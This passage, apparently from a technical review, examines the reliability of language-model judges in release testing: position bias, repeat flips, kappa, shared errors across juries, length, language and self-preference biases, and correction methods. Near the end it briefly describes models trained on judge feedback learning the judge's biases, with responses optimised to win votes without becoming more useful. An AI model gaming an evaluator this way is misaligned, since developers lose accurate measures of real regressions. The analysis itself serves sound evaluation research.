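The simple model predicts that flips occur mainly in close pairs, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) directly supports this. Its judges, which included GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared texts from two collections. When the researchers sorted the pairs into four groups by the size of the gap between the texts, most of the position bias was in the close pairs. The study also found that a judge's overall consistency only weakly predicted how well it ranked the texts. A judge that flips on very close pairs may still rank the rest correctly.

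Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs that flipped and the pairs that didn't were almost equally similar in meaning, averaging 0.876 and 0.868 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is at most weak evidence against the prediction, because nearly all of their pairs were close paraphrases of the same length. Similar wording is also a poor measure of d, since one wrong number can make an otherwise identical summary much worse. Their explanation is that judges rely on position when they have little else to go on, which fits the model.

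The flips were also concentrated in comparisons of content. When the judges assessed each criterion separately, after analysing each summary and with ties allowed, the two orders produced different verdicts on 43% of pairs for informativeness but only 4% for fluency (medians across the eight settings). This is a problem for release tests, because a developer needs the judge to decide reliably which response left out an important fact.

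Shaik and colleagues tested whether a verdict that flips when the responses swap places still contains useful information. They used JudgeBench, where each pair has a known correct response. The judges' verdicts flipped on 32% to 50% of 534 pairs. The verdict from the first order was right on 47% to 51% of the flipped pairs, which is about chance, and on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs. Agreement between the two orders is therefore a useful sign, but these judges were still wrong on about a third of the stable pairs.

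### Why judges favour a position

Researchers have proposed several causes in how language models process text, but most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks, such as finding a fact in a long document.

*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes three features of current models that may contribute:

- **Position encodings** tell the model how far apart two pieces of text are. The common types weaken the influence of distant text, which favours whatever came most recently.
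- **Attention sinks** work in the opposite direction. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and models give a large share of it to the very first words, whatever those words mean.
- **The causal mask** lets each word draw only on the words before it, which also gives the model information about position.

The combined effect is often U-shaped. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long input, and that the network's early layers play a critical part. These opposing forces could explain why some judges favour the first response and others the second, but they don't predict which one a given judge will favour. The first response also rarely starts the judge prompt, because the instructions and the user's request usually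 come before it.

Training may add to the bias. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) suggests that models that sort search results learn to favour early positions because relevant passages are unevenly spread in their training data. This is a hypothesis about a different task, and a judge's training data may have no such imbalance.

Uneven attention isn't a complete explanation either. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that they preferred early ones, even though attention patterns varied considerably between models. Reversing the numbering didn't remove the preference, which suggests that the models responded to the order itself rather than to labels such as "1", at least with long lists.

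The best evidence comes from *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), which changed the internal workings of 41 open-weight judges while they ran. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that each direct part of a model's attention, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by only about 3%. Much of the bias in these judges therefore depends on particular heads. The experiment doesn't show why training produced such heads, and a developer who uses a closed model can't switch them off.

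### Random order

The simplest fix is to choose the order at random for each prompt. In the example with identical models, the candidate then wins 60% of the comparisons where it comes first and 40% of those where it comes second, so its expected overall win rate is 50%. This removes the false regression and still takes only one call per prompt. Putting each model first on exactly half of the prompts is slightly better, because it prevents an uneven split by chance.

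Randomizing the order balances the errors but doesn't remove them. If the position bonus is larger than the true margin on a prompt, the order decides the verdict. A developer who reads through the candidate's losses will find many that are due only to the order, but can't tell which ones because each pair has only one verdict.

The order effect also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer the candidate in 40% of comparisons on a set of similar prompts. With an order effect as strong as the one estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, the candidate would win about 1% of comparisons when shown first and about 99% when shown second. The average would be 49.6%, which few tests could distinguish from 50%.

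### Both orders

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments and shows which verdicts depend on position. Evaluators commonly count a pair as a tie when its two verdicts disagree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does.

This rule can leave few winners. In *WARP* (2026), which used a panel of five judges, tie rates under the same rule included 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79% to 86% for Amazon Nova Pro. When the judges picked a winner, they agreed with one another 85% to 100% of the time. In the summaries study, at most 1.7% of three-model sets contained a circular preference when a judge had a stable winner in every pair. The remaining verdicts show fairly dependably what judges prefer, but the test needs more prompts to collect enough of them.

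Mukherjee and Sitaram found that averaging the results from both orders raised agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5% across 50 judges and eight benchmarks. But on LLMBar, where the worse answer is the more superficially attractive one, averaging lowered agreement from 48.3% to 45.6%. Position bias had partly masked the judges' preference for longer answers, and removing it made them follow that preference more consistently. Swapping the order can't correct a bias like this, which depends on the response and not on its position.

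When swapping the order changes which response the judge prefers, a developer can still get some information by asking how strong each preference is. Suppose the judge picks the first response both times, but calls it "much better" when it is the baseline's and "slightly better" when it is the candidate's. Being shown first helps both responses equally, so the difference in strength suggests that the baseline's is better. Zarei and colleagues added up signed strengths in this way when they compared their judges to each other. They had no human labels, so they couldn't check whether the combined verdicts were more accurate.

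They also tested a more elaborate fix. The judge first analyses each summary alone, as in PRePair, then compares the two on each criterion and may call a tie. The same analyses are used in both orders. In all eight settings, this reduced total disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without the analyses or the tie option. For GPT-5-mini with the summaries first, disagreement fell from 50% to 28%.

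Much of that consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Without the tie option, the same analyses produced a consistent winner on 37% to 73%, but also many more flips. A tie is the right answer if two responses are equally good, but a judge that calls a tie whenever it is unsure will miss subtle regressions, just as a judge that flips will.

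Evaluators may eventually be able to run the second order only on pairs whose verdict is likely to flip. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from a judge's internal activations, recorded just before the first verdict. When given a random pair that flipped and a random pair that didn't, the classifier ranked the flipping pair higher 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. Predictions from the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the probabilities behind its verdict and the lengths of the responses reached only 51% to 78%. The method requires access to the judge's internals, and the researchers didn't measure how many calls it would save.

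### Estimating the order effect

Instead of discarding flips, a developer can estimate the order effect and subtract it. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise results into a score for each model. The difference between two scores gives the log-odds that one model beats the other. (If p is the probability of a win, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so 50% corresponds to zero.) Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version with an order term b for each judge:

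log-odds that the candidate wins = candidate's score − baseline's score + b, if the candidate comes first

log-odds that the candidate wins = candidate's score − baseline's score − b, if the candidate comes second

For a release test with two models, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the candidate's win rate separately for the comparisons where it came first and those where it came second.
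2. Convert both rates to log-odds.
3. Halve their sum to get the difference between the models, and halve their difference to get the order effect.

Suppose the candidate wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −2.94. Their mean is −0.37, which converts back to a win rate of about 41%. Averaging 90% and 5% directly gives 47.5%, which would hide most of the regression. The correction hardly matters when the bias is milder. Rates of 55% and 35% give 44.8% with the correction and 45% as a plain average.

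The calculation works only if the candidate appears first in some comparisons and second in others. Zhang, Meng and colleagues prove that data from a single order gives only the sum of the true preference and the order effect, so more data in the same order cannot separate them. The two orders don't have to use the same prompts. A developer who has randomised the order already has the data for these three steps.

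With three or more models, showing each pair in only one order can be enough to estimate the position bias b. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. When the three log-odds are added, each model's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the scores cancel and leave 3b.

Cai and colleagues tested the approach on three sets of human preferences, with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. The order effects differed in size and sign. For one experiment, they chose the five judges most sensitive to order, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. A ranking that ignored the order became much worse, while rankings with the order term stayed stable.

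Swapping the order for 5% of prompts may be too few for a release test. If a developer judges 500 prompts with the baseline first and swaps only 25 of them, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 5 points when the models are close. Splitting 500 calls evenly between the two orders reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points if the bias is mild.

The model also assumes that the order effect is the same for every pair. When Cai and colleagues broke this assumption in a simulation, the errors in their estimates grew but didn't become severe. A second assumption, that one score difference applies to all prompts, matters more when the prompts vary widely. A single difference can't describe a candidate that is much better at coding and slightly worse at everything else, so a developer may need to fit the model separately for each type of prompt.

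### Calibration on human labels

Even without the order effect, a judge may not prefer what people prefer. DIAL first estimates each judge's scores without the order effect and finds the pattern that the judges share. To account for differences from human preferences, it then uses a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the scale of that pattern, and can give the human data more weight when the judges prove unreliable.

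In simulations with at most 200 human comparisons, taking the pattern from the judges and using human data only to set its scale reduced excess prediction error by a factor of 8 to 14, compared with using human data alone. The simulations assumed that people and judges broadly agreed. In the real data, the shared pattern fitted non-English prompts poorly until the researchers estimated it separately for those prompts.

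This stage reduces the number of human labels needed when many models are compared. With 20 models, there are 19 score differences to estimate, and the shared pattern reduces them to a single scaling factor. With one candidate and one baseline, there is already only one difference, so the stage doesn't reduce the number of labels. It would be more useful to a developer who keeps judgments from a long series of versions. For a single release, human labels mainly help to check whether the judge's preferences are right.

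### Order effects in separate scores

Scoring each response alone doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the scoring instructions have an order too. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues gave six open-weight judges a rubric with a description for each score from 1 to 5, and rearranged the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without a position preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions almost equally often.

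The order of the rubric doesn't shift every score equally, so using the same rubric for the candidate and the baseline doesn't fully cancel the bias. Changing the order changed which response scored higher for 15% to 41% of prompts. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the results.

Averaging scores over several random orders reduces the bias. For the judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two thirds as much as using ten, and using five improved it about 85% as much. Scoring each of two responses three times takes six calls per prompt, compared with two for a swap pair.

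## How reliable the judge is, and what it prefers besides quality

Showing every pair in both orders removes only errors caused by the order of the responses. In the refund example, a judge could wrongly pick the candidate's friendly false promise in both orders, every time it sees the pair. Another judge could make the same mistake, and so could a person who hasn't read the refund policy.

A judge's verdicts can therefore be consistent and match those of other judges and of people, yet still be factually wrong. Consistency, agreement with other judges, agreement with people and factual accuracy each need a separate test.

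### Agreement with itself

The simplest test is to ask a judge the same question many times. The repeat flip rate is the share of its verdicts that differ from the most common one:

repeat flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict / all votes)

If 50 repeats give 40 votes for the baseline, 7 for the candidate and 3 ties, the repeat flip rate is 20%.

Yagubyan measured this on 29 tasks in ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each task had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges compared each pair 50 times and also scored each response alone 50 times. They ran at the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

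| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean repeat flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median repeat flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest repeat flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips at all | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean repeat flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Mean gap between the two responses' scores (out of 10) | 0.19 | 0.36 |

*Results for two judges on 29 tasks, from Yagubyan.*

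Across both judges, the mean flip rate was 13.6%, and 28% of tasks had a rate above 20%. The medians were much lower because the flips were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Both judges had rates below 5% on knowledge and role-play questions, but on coding the rate was 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. These category figures are rough because each category had only two to four tasks. A task's flip rate can exceed 50% because a tie counts as a third verdict, so the most common verdict may have less than half the votes.

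GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 tasks even at temperature 0, which should make a judge give the same answer every time. The changes probably came from small rounding differences when the provider's servers process many requests together. The open-weight judges that Shaik and colleagues tested didn't change their verdicts, so the cause may be more in how the model is served than in the model itself.

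Both judges picked winners even though their scores for the two responses barely differed. Yagubyan concludes that a forced comparison can create a winner where no real difference exists. The scores may instead be too coarse to show a small difference, as they often were in Landesberg's experiment. A high repeat flip rate supports Yagubyan's explanation, while a low rate suggests that the scores are too coarse, although it could also come from a consistent preference for something other than quality.

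### How many repeats make a stable verdict

Yagubyan then drew random samples from the 50 votes to see how many were needed to match the full majority. A single vote matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%.

Majority voting takes more votes to become reliable than you would expect from the average flip rate. If every task had a flip rate of 13.6% and there were only two possible verdicts, three votes would give the right majority about 95% of the time. The 14 easier tasks did reach 95% with 3 votes, but the 15 harder ones needed 15 votes to reach 90%. A developer can save calls by repeating every comparison a few times, then using the remaining calls on pairs where the first votes disagree.

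The numbers may not carry over to other judges, because both judges were small models from one provider, and larger or newer ones may be more consistent. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses between repeats, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than noise. Because the pairs were deliberately close, the study is a reasonable guide to release tests, where successive versions are often just as close, but not to benchmarks that compare strong models with weak ones.

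A very stable judge can still be a poor one, since a judge that always picked the first response would agree with itself perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including models released up to early 2026. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of the 16 judges tested for consistency, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 and was among the three least accurate on a benchmark of factual correctness.

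### Agreement between judges, and what kappa adds

On Yagubyan's 29 tasks, the two judges' majority verdicts agreed 22 times, or 76%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Yagubyan's judges had a kappa of 0.51, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. Their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

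Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict dominates. Suppose two judges choose verdicts independently at random, each calling a tie 90% of the time and picking the candidate and the baseline 5% of the time each. They would agree on about 82% of pairs, but their kappa would be 0.

Kappa can also mislead when it is compared with an agreement percentage that covers different data. Norman and colleagues report that their judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap seems to come from ties, which judges often fail to recognise, because the percentages leave out the pairs that people called ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance agreement of about a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.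 Their typical kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties.

### Why more votes don't remove shared errors

Repeating a comparison helps only if the judge is usually right about that pair. If a judge picks the wrong response 70% of the time, taking the majority of 11 votes raises the error rate to about 92%.

A jury, which is a panel of different judges that vote on each pair, can remove more. Suppose a jury has J judges, and each gives K verdicts. If the errors add up and their parts are independent, the variance of the jury's average error is:

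S + P/J + N/(J × K)

N is the random noise in a single verdict, P is the variation from tastes that differ between judges, and S is the variation from errors that all judges share. More repeats reduce only the effect of N. More judges reduce the effects of both N and P, but not S.

Recent evidence suggests that S is large. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Both assessed relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on each. The five best judges agreed with one another more (kappa 0.46) than with people (0.28). Their overall error rate was 38%, but when one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time.

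Each of the five judges was wrong on 31% to 40% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 0.6% of comparisons. In fact, they all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9%. In more than half of those cases, they picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. Some of these errors may be the annotator's, since only one person labelled each comparison before a review, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

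A jury of five judges was right on 68.2% of judgments, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at 68.8%. Adding weaker judges lowered accuracy to 64.9% with nine judges and 63.7% with twelve. Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either, because judges from the same family agreed with one another about as often as judges from different families did, apart from two very similar Llama models.

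Juries do better when their judges have opposite biases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *UDA* that GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did on Arena-Hard, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. They trained a small network to adjust each judge's ratings towards the consensus, which raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts. But they acknowledge that a preference most judges share, such as one for long answers, will remain in the consensus.

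In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tried to identify which of a jury's verdicts were likely to be wrong. The majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and on 23% of items from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Ba and colleagues suggest that judges can agree for the same wrong reason because they share training data, preference training and ideas of good style.

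Their method gives each verdict a risk score without using any correct answers. The score rises when:

- the jury as a whole is close to undecided
- individual judges are unsure, or give verdicts that the other judges' answers wouldn't predict
- the judges' preferences change with the order of the responses or the wording of the criteria

Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, the error rate fell to 19.5% on Chatbot Arena and 6.2% on MMLU. The best of four simpler risk measures did nearly as well on Chatbot Arena, at 22.2%. A developer could use such a score to choose which verdicts a person should check, but many of the low-risk verdicts on Chatbot Arena were still wrong, judged by a single user's vote.

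### Agreement with people

A result of 68.8% is only slightly better than always giving the most common human verdict for each language and criterion, which would have been right 66.0% of the time in the comparisons of Mikhailov and colleagues. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than that. Annotators called a tie on 94.6% of safety judgments and 72.4% of truthfulness judgments, but on only 13.8% for overall quality. Three judges were right on just 6% of the safety judgments in Yoruba because they almost always named a winner. A developer who asks such a judge which response is safer will often get a winner where people see no difference.

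Reading the judge's explanations may not expose these mistakes, because an explanation can be clear and consistent even when the verdict is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations without seeing the responses and work out which verdict each one supported. When the judge was wrong, the readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%.

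Agreement also depends heavily on the task. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, tested judges on three software tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing code from a description, and summarising code. They took 50 instructions per task and collected three responses to each from a pool of 12 coding models. Two people scored every response from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparisons, a response counted as better if its average score was at least half a point higher, which left about a third of the pairs as ties.

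| | Translating code | Writing code | Summarising code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pairwise accuracy | 57.3% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| Best judging method, pairwise accuracy | 65.3% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o, same verdict after swapping the order | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| Best judging method, correlation of separate scores with human scores | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between the two people's scores | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

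*Agreement with human evaluators, from Wang and colleagues. Guessing would give a pairwise accuracy of 33.3%.*

When the judges scored responses separately, they came close to human agreement on translated code but were almost useless on summaries. One summary explained a function step by step, although the task called for a brief description. Human raters gave it 2.75 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave it 5 and praised the detail.

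Wang and colleagues recommend scoring responses separately, because the pairwise verdicts were less accurate and usually changed when the responses were swapped. Later studies with newer judges, such as Landesberg's, support pairwise judging instead. Wang's study design may also have slightly favoured separate scoring, since the human "preferences" were derived from separate scores rather than direct comparisons. The differences between tasks are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that a judge that works well on one kind of prompt may fail on another, so a developer needs human labels for each main kind of work in the test.

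### Agreement with the facts

People can prefer a wrong answer, so a judge that agrees with them isn't necessarily accurate. Norman and colleagues tested the same judges for agreement with the expert preferences in MT-Bench and for accuracy on the known correct responses in JudgeBench.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
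| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% |

*Selected results, leaving out human ties, from Norman and colleagues.*

Llama 3.3 70B looks as good as the best judges on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it is 30 points behind them and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people could easily end up with one that often prefers the wrong answer.

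The best recent judges do very well on checkable questions. They may do better still in practice, because Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison fair. But a strong model can work out the answers in JudgeBench subjects such as mathematics and coding, whereas it can't work out a shop's refund limit.

### Finding the better model with unreliable verdicts

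A judge can be wrong about many individual responses and still identify the better model overall. Suppose the candidate's response is better on 40% of prompts and the baseline's on 60%. A judge that is right 70% of the time, whichever response is better, would give the candidate 46% of the wins (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). The baseline still comes out ahead by a smaller margin, and with enough prompts the difference will be clear.

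This works only if the errors are balanced. Suppose the judge is biased toward the candidate's style and is right on 90% of the prompts where the candidate is better, but only 50% of those where the baseline is better. The candidate gets 66% of the wins (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5), so the worse model looks much better. The judge's overall accuracy is also 66%, only slightly below the 70% in the first case.

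In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), eight open-weight models solved math problems from three datasets and then judged pairs of solutions. The judges reliably identified which model was better overall. When exactly one of the two solutions was correct, the strongest judges picked it at most about 80% of the time, and their accuracy depended on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the much stronger model was right, but it was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

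The researchers suspect that judges partly respond to the confident style of stronger models. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the writing, such as the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, without considering the reasoning. The problems themselves may be another cause. A problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak model gets right is probably unusual, and a judge may make the same mistake as the strong model.

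Either way, this is a problem for regression testing. If a candidate is better overall, its behavioural regressions are cases where the generally weaker baseline gave the better response, and the judges did worst on those cases. The effect was smaller when the two models were close in ability, as successive versions often are, and judges have improved a great deal at mathematics since 2024. Even so, a correct overall result isn't evidence that the judge caught the individual regressions.

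### Length and style

Many judges favour long responses, although recent studies disagree about how much. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench). They recommend that developers stop treating length as a main concern with ordinary pairwise prompts.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with human annotators. The judges picked the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%, and ten of the judges picked it more often than the annotators did. For overall quality, the gap between judges and annotators disappeared when the two responses were within 25% of each other in length, but rose to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

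The association between length and rank was much stronger in medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), judges ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position in the list given to the judge. In simulated consultations of four to eight turns, the difference was between 2.7 and 3 places.

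None of these figures isolates a preference for length itself. A longer medical answer may also be more complete, and people prefer longer responses too. This makes the near-zero result the hardest to interpret, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would correlate with length if better answers tended to be longer. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one benchmark for this measurement, and they warn against generalising from it.

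In a release test, it is safest to check whether response length explains the candidate's lead. A developer can compare the average lengths of the two versions' responses, then recalculate the win share using only pairs of similar length. If the candidate writes 60% more than the baseline and its lead disappears in those pairs, people should look at what the extra text adds. Length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts for length across the whole test by estimating the win rate if both responses were equally long.

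Formatting creates the same problem. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which bullet points and other formatting affected verdicts. An update can easily change how often a model uses headings or lists, usually across thousands of responses at once, so even a slight preference on the judge's part can move the win share in one direction.

### Language

Judges are also less accurate in some languages than in others. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to multiple-choice questions professionally translated from English into 14 languages. On average, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges' accuracy was close to chance. The gaps between languages were larger in the humanities and social sciences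 than in mathematics and engineering.

Most judges favoured answers in English over answers in another language, and some did so even when the question was in that other language. Suppose an update makes a model answer some French questions in English. A French speaker would call that a regression, but a judge with this preference might count it as an improvement.

One explanation is that judges favour familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each next word. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4. Judges still favoured English when the two answers were equally predictable, so familiarity explains only part of the bias.

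Studies differ on which languages show the most agreement between judges and people. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, agreement was highest in Hindi. But Hindi annotators almost never called a tie on overall quality, while Urdu annotators called one a third of the time, so the result may reflect how people used the tie option more than how well the judges handle Hindi. A developer with users in several languages should calculate the win share separately for each language and needs speakers of those languages to check the verdicts.

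### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a strong model that usually picks its own answers may be right to do so.

Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered the 620 medical questions. Each model then ranked all eight answers, in random order and without names. For every answer, the researchers calculated:

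rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

A positive value means that the judge placed its own answer closer to the top than the others did.

| Model | Average rank of its answers | Rank bias as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 |
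| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 |

*Results on 620 medical questions, from Ansari and colleagues. Rank 1 is the best and 8 the worst.*

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Each answer had seven rivals, so this moved a judge's own answer past about 17% of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

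When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the model names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, so hiding the names is not what keeps it down. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. The researchers think judges respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Scores could hide the bias. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher.

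*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what earlier studies called self-preference comes from the judge's difficulty with the question. Those studies often looked at questions where the judge's own answer was worse and counted how often it chose that answer anyway. But a model that couldn't answer a question well will probably also struggle to judge answers to it. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about half the time, even if it has no preference for it.

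Their control replaces the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model:

1. Find a question where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for that answer.
5. Subtract the probability in step 4 from the one in step 2. Only the remainder counts as self-preference.

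The researchers applied this to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries a 47.2% chance of winning, 22.8 points less than it gave other models' worse summaries. But some of the bias was real. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own worse answers to AlpacaEval instructions a 22.3% chance, 11.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

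The objection applies to only part of the medical study. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. That would look like self-preference in the two Qwen models, whose answers the panel placed near the bottom. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra would show a negative bias, because the other judges placed their answers well above the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol would show a bias of only about 0.2 places, far below the measured 2.94. Uncertainty therefore can't explain the strongest results.

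The study by Ansari and colleagues has a different weakness. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study used the other seven judges as the reference. If GPT-5.6 Sol was right to rate its own answers higher than the other judges did, the difference would still count as bias. A model will also tend to favour answers whose medical content matches what it would write, whether or not it recognises the style. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues may remove some real bias from the measurement when the substitute answer comes from a related model, because a preference for the whole model family would cancel out.

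In a third comparison, Mikhailov and colleagues checked judges against human preferences and unrelated judges. In nine of twelve combinations, a judge favoured responses from its own family by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. The effect averaged 5.7 points for overall quality but only 1.7 for safety, so narrower questions may reduce it. It also varied within a family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but was 7 points harder on those of an older GPT-4.

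Together, the studies provide strong evidence that some current judges favor their own answers, but only weak evidence of how large this bias typically is. Its direction also varies. GPT-4o, for example, underrated its own answers on Arena-Hard. A developer therefore can't assume a standard correction and has to measure the bias of the judge in use.

### When one developer makes all three models

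In a release test, the candidate and the baseline usually come from the same developer, and often the judge does too. This can be harmless. The judge's preference depends on differences:

judge's margin = (candidate's quality − baseline's quality) + (bias towards candidate − bias towards baseline)

A judge's bias towards its own model family cancels out if it favours both versions equally, but not if one version resembles the judge more than the other. A developer who uses the baseline as the judge may see regressions that don't exist, because the candidate's unfamiliar style counts against it. With a judge built on the candidate, the developer could instead miss real regressions.

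Training can create the same imbalance. Zhou and colleagues name learning from AI feedback as one of the main uses of pairwise judges. In this kind of training, a judge picks the better of two responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the winner. The model then learns the judge's biases along with its sound preferences. If the judge slightly overvalues long answers, the new version will tend to write longer ones.

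If the developer then tests that version with the same judge or a similar one, the judge will favour the habits it helped to create, and the win share will partly measure how well the training matched the judge's preferences. More generally, responses can be optimised to win a judge's vote without becoming more useful to people. These studies don't measure how much such training inflates a win share, but they make the risk plausible, because the biases they found are large enough to matter when two versions are closely matched.

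A second judge from another developer is a useful check, especially if its verdicts differ sharply from the first judge's, but judges that agree may share the same mistake. It is better to have people compare a random sample of the pairs without knowing which version wrote each response. The developer can then calculate the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the candidate and pairs where they preferred the baseline. If the judge is right on 90% of the first group and only 50% of the second, its errors favour the candidate, so a high win share doesn't justify shipping it.

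## From many verdicts to a release decision

Even when the judge's errors are balanced, the developer still has to turn hundreds of verdicts into one release decision. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, the candidate won 130 pairs and the baseline won 170, so the candidate's win share was about 43% of the decisive pairs. The other 200 pairs were indecisive, meaning they ended in a tie or an order flip.

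### Counting ties and order flips

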